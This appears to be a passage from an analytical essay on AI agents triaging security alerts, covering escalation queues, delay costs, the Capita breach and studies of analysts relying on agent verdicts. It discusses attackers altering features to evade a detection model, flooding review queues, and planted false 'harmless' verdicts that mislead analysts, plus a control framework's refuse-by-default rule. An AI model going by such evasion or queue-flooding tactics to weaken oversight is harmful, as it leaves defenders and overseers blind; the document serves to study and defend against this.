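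A stronger guarantee is possible if the agent uses only evidence the attacker can't change. In the accountant's case, an intruder can choose which country a login seems to come from, but probably can't change the record of whether the accountant badged into the office that morning. If none of the agent's evidence changes, its answer doesn't either, even if the attacker knows the model, the threshold and the calibration set.

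Li tested this on the third dataset by removing every feature that the attacker controls and every feature that changed when those did, which left five. In 180 attempts across three models, the attack never changed the model's input, and accuracy was 86–92% with or without an attack. With all their features, the same models were over 99% accurate on ordinary traffic but only 5–12% accurate under attack. Removing the features therefore lowered accuracy on ordinary traffic by 7 to 14 points.

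This guarantee depends on a correct list of what the attacker can change. One of the five remaining features was connection duration, which an attacker could presumably extend by sending data more slowly. Li found the dependent features by trying random alterations, which could have missed others. The proof rules out any effect from the alterations it covers, but ordinary traffic must still resemble the calibration data. A software update that changes normal traffic can invalidate the threshold even without an attacker.

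## What happens to the cases an agent declines?

The cost-based rule adds a fixed penalty of 2 for every case the agent declines, and a limit on wrong actions adds none. But by Li's error conservation, declining a case the agent would have got wrong only passes the error on. Suppose the agent gives the accountant's 3 a.m. login a 0.77 chance of being an attack and declines the case. The alert joins a queue, and any intruder carries on until an analyst reaches it. If nobody ever does, declining has the same effect as closing the alert.

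### How long a declined alert waits

If a firm gets 10,000 alerts a day and its agent passes 18% of them to analysts, about the share that AIDA escalated, the analysts have 1,800 alerts to review. At 25 an hour each, that takes 72 analyst-hours a day, or three analysts on duty at all times with no breaks.

The 18% figure depends on the base rate, because about 18% of the alerts in AIDA's test were attacks. If only 1% were attacks and the error rates stayed the same, the agent would pass on about 213 alerts a day, which is under nine analyst-hours of work.

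The pace of 25 an hour is also optimistic for difficult cases. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports times that work out at about 2.3 minutes for an unaided analyst to judge one suspicious email. (The table gives the times in seconds, but only minutes fit the totals.) Full investigations take longer. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied analysts at a university who used an AI assistant on 108 tickets. The three main users had median times of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes per ticket, including interruptions. At those speeds, 1,800 reviews would take 228 to 618 hours.

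*SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, treats escalated cases as a queue with several reviewers, in which cases arrive at random and reviews vary in length. Under those assumptions, three analysts could never keep up with 75 cases an hour, because they can't make up for quiet minutes later. A fourth analyst raises capacity to 100 an hour, with these results:

| New cases per hour | Average wait for a review |
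|---|---|
| 75 | 1 minute |
| 90 | 5 minutes |
| 99 | 59 minutes |
| 110 | No stable average; 2.4 hours after one day, and rising |

Going from 90 to 99 cases an hour makes the wait about 12 times as long.

Reports of software flaws seem to queue in a similar way. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (2026) examined 1,672 resolved issues from Apache software projects. The mean time to resolve an issue was 10.7 times the median, so a few issues waited far longer than most. Backlog size also tended to rise with the product of the arrival rate and the average delay, as queueing theory predicts.

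### How delay changes the threshold

With the earlier costs (20 for a wrong isolation, 100 for a missed attack and 2 for a review), a delay that cost 8 lowered the threshold for isolating from 0.90 to 0.64. Now suppose each hour an intruder stays active costs 8. If the wait is W hours and the probability of an attack is p, declining costs 2 + 8Wp.

| Wait | Cost of declining at p = 0.5 | Isolate if p is at least | Close if p is at most |
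|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.90 | 0.020 |
| 1 hour | 6 | 0.64 | 0.022 |
| 5 hours | 22 | 0.30 | 0.033 |
| 11 hours | 46 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Once the wait reaches 11 hours, declining is never the cheapest choice. A firm that kept its original 0.90 threshold would send analysts many cases that cost more to delay than to decide automatically. But if the firm adjusts the threshold to the wait, the agent isolates machines on weaker evidence whenever the queue is long. At p = 0.30, seven in ten isolations would be wrong, so the firm might reasonably prefer to hire another analyst.

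A declined case also delays every case behind it. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) propose sending a social media post to a human reviewer only if the expected loss from relying on the machine is greater than the estimated loss from the extra congestion, which depends on how many similar posts are already waiting. In simulations, this rule did substantially better than rules that ignored congestion. But they assume that reviewers are always right.

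Because the system gets labels only for the posts people review, Lykouris and Weng also reserve some reviewing time for posts whose labels would improve later decisions. A security firm could do the same with a few of the alerts its agent closes.

### What an intruder gains from delay

In real incidents, some hours of delay do more harm than others. In 2023 an intruder broke into Capita, a British outsourcing company. According to the *Capita plc and CPSL monetary penalty notice* from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), a malicious file reached an employee's computer at 07:52 on 22 March. Security software raised a high-priority alert at 08:00, and by 12:21 the intruder was using an administrator account. Capita quarantined the computer 58 hours after the alert, but by then the intruder had access to other systems. Data theft began on 29 March,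 and ransomware followed on 31 March. The breach affected 6.6 million people, according to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025).

This alert waited for a person, as a declined case would, although no AI agent had declined it. Capita had one analyst per shift and answered fewer than 30% of such alerts within its one-hour target. Its operations centre couldn't isolate the computer automatically. The ICO concluded that a response within an hour, or at least within four, would probably have contained the attack. In a case like this, the average wait matters less than the share of alerts that wait too long for the attack to be contained.

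There is less evidence about attackers who flood a queue on purpose. Capita told the ICO that its analysts had been unusually busy, and high-priority alerts had doubled in the three weeks before the break-in. But response times had been just as bad in quieter months, and an increase that came before the intruder does not show deliberate flooding.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated the security monitoring of a large technology company. When the number of people and the amount of traffic grew tenfold, the share of attacks that one detection system could find with at most ten false positives a day fell from 62% to 32%. Canale also overloaded the software that processes events. Queueing the excess events preserved every attack but put the system hours to days behind. Dropping events kept the delay to about a minute but lost attacks. The extra load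 was ordinary activity, so these tests show what attackers could achieve by flooding the system, but not that they do this.

### How analysts use machine verdicts

The analyst who reviews a case also has to make a good decision, and the agent's output can influence that decision. Chowdhury and Tanvir studied this in January 2026, but with simulated analysts. They trained two classifiers on the UNSW-NB15 network data, treated each traffic record as an alert, and used a fixed rule to simulate an analyst's response to each of three displays.

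| Display | Simulated analyst escalates at | Missed attacks, logistic regression | False alarms, logistic regression | Missed attacks, random forest | False alarms, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted label only | 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Raw confidence | 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Calibrated confidence with cost-based advice | 0.09 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

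The third display looks far better mainly because its rule escalates alerts at a much lower probability, 0.09. An added safety rule escalates uncertain alerts, those between 0.45 and 0.55, but it never changes a decision because the first rule already escalates them. The experiment assumes analysts would follow the advice, so it can't show whether they would. The simulation also ignores overload, since each false alarm carries the same penalty however many there are. Chowdhury and Tanvir plan a test with 40 people.

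A wrong verdict can sway real analysts. The Russian article *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026) reports that analysts missed three times as many attacks when an AI had called them safe. This figure probably comes from Bono's randomized trial at Microsoft, in which 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails that users had reported as suspicious. Microsoft's agent made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono relabelled some malicious ones as harmless and attached a plausible explanation.

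Analysts who saw the false verdict missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% for analysts working without the agent. Each analyst judged only one such email, so the percentages correspond to about 26 of 56 analysts and 9 of 52. The result applies to planted errors in phishing triage and may not hold for other attacks. Some trust in the agent was reasonable, since Bono had told the analysts that its "not malicious" verdicts were 95% correct. False "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect, as 54% of analysts accepted them and 48% of those working without the agent made the same mistake.

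This reliance makes a review less valuable. Suppose 5% of the emails that the agent calls harmless are malicious. With the earlier costs, closing one costs 5 on average. Ignoring reviewers' false alarms, an unaided review costs 2 + 0.17 × 5 = 2.85, but a review by someone who has seen the verdict costs 2 + 0.46 × 5 = 4.3. Bono concludes that analysts shouldn't review emails the agent considers harmless, and Microsoft's product closes them automatically. At these costs, however, a review is still slightly better than closing the email, though a small increase in the cost of a review would reverse that.

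Banstola and colleagues observed how analysts handled 40 tickets that the assistant had labelled uncertain. The analysts closed 26 as harmless, left 12 uncertain and judged two malicious. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of network tunnel. The analysts knew that students at the university often set up such tunnels, but the assistant had no tool for finding this out.

Analysts deleted the assistant's stated uncertainty from 26 reports across all 108 tickets. Nobody independently checked who was right. If a firm later used such reports as calibration labels, it would treat doubtful cases as settled.

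Analysts make mistakes even without a misleading verdict. According to figures cited in *SIR-Bench* (2026), analysts under time pressure typically detect 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. The agent in that test detected 97.1% of attacks and rejected 73.4% of false alarms, so handing a case to a person helps most when the person knows something the agent doesn't.

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a reviewer who recognizes 90% of attacks. When the reviewer checks every alert instead of 12% of them, the false alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the detection rate also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%.

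These errors change the cost rule even without a queue. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of attacks and wrongly isolate machines in 20% of harmless cases. Declining then costs 2 + 10p + 4(1 − p), or 6 + 6p, and the threshold for isolating falls from 0.90 to 0.54.

### Ways of declining

An agent can decline a case in ways that leave the analyst less work. Antipov argues that it should hand over the original records and a list of what it couldn't establish. The university study supports this. At first, the assistant described its search results in text, and analysts hardly used the assistant because they had to repeat its searches to check the results. After the researchers added automatic screenshots of the sources, analysts used the assistant more, and 90% of later tickets kept at least some of the screenshots. Other features changed too, so the screenshots may not explain all of the increase.

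In cases like the tunnels, it would help if the agent named the missing fact. If the assistant had asked whether such tunnels were normal on this network, one answer might have settled all 15 tickets. On another 12 tickets, analysts had to fill in details such as the device or user by hand. Given Bono's results, the agent may do better to leave out a tentative "probably harmless" when it hands over a case.

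The agent could also take a reversible holding action while the case waits. Suppose it isolates the accountant's laptop for one hour, which costs 8 if the login was harmless, and an analyst then reviews the case. If isolation stops the attack, the expected cost at p = 0.77 is 2 + 8 × 0.23 = 3.84. Leaving the laptop online for that hour would cost 2 + 8 × 0.77 = 8.16, and an ordinary isolation without a review would cost 4.6. An immediate review would cost only 2, so the holding action is worthwhile only because of the delay.

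A hold is useless if it expires before anyone reviews the case, or if the intruder has already moved elsewhere, as happened at Capita. SARC recommends refusing an action by default when nobody can review it in time. That default is sensible for deleting data, but refusing to isolate a compromised machine leaves the intruder free to continue.

Further investigation often takes the fewest resources, because it can settle a case before it reaches the queue. AIDA never made a final decision on an attack alert without first finding some records. Tsegai and colleagues report that it escalated 23 of the 26 attacks that all five standard designs had closed. But more searching can't supply a fact that no log contains, such as whether the accountant is travelling.

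### When nobody would read the alert

All these comparisons assume that an analyst would otherwise read the alert, but surveys suggest that this is often untrue. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Dropzone AI survey which found that firms never investigate 55% of their alerts, and only 2% of organizations fully investigate every one. Antipov cites a Vectra AI survey in which 63% of alerts went unhandled. Both companies sell security products, and the survey answers are estimates by staff.

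If 100 of a firm's 10,000 daily alerts are attacks and analysts read a random 45% of them all, they would see about 45 attacks in 4,500 reviews. The simplest agent that Tsegai and colleagues tested missed 40.4% of attacks but escalated almost no harmless alerts. At those rates, analysts would see about 60 attacks in roughly 70 reviews. Even a poor agent could therefore be an improvement, though the advantage would be smaller if analysts already read the most suspicious alerts first.

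The agent also saved analysts a lot of time in Bono's trial. On the original emails, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without it. About 83% of the gain came from not having to read the emails that the agent classified as harmless.

Canale's simulation shows why it still matters which alerts an agent may close. When a language model judged every alert from one detection system, it removed about 90% of the false positives but also 31–44% of the attacks that the system had detected. In a better design, a fixed policy sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and Google's Gemini 4 could close the others only when it was highly confident. False positives fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, and the model missed none of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict. In three new simulations, it missed four of 23.

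A firm can limit this risk by using the agent only on alerts that its analysts wouldn't have read. Wrongly closing one then loses little, since nobody would have investigated it. But every alert the agent passes to an analyst still takes time away from another case.
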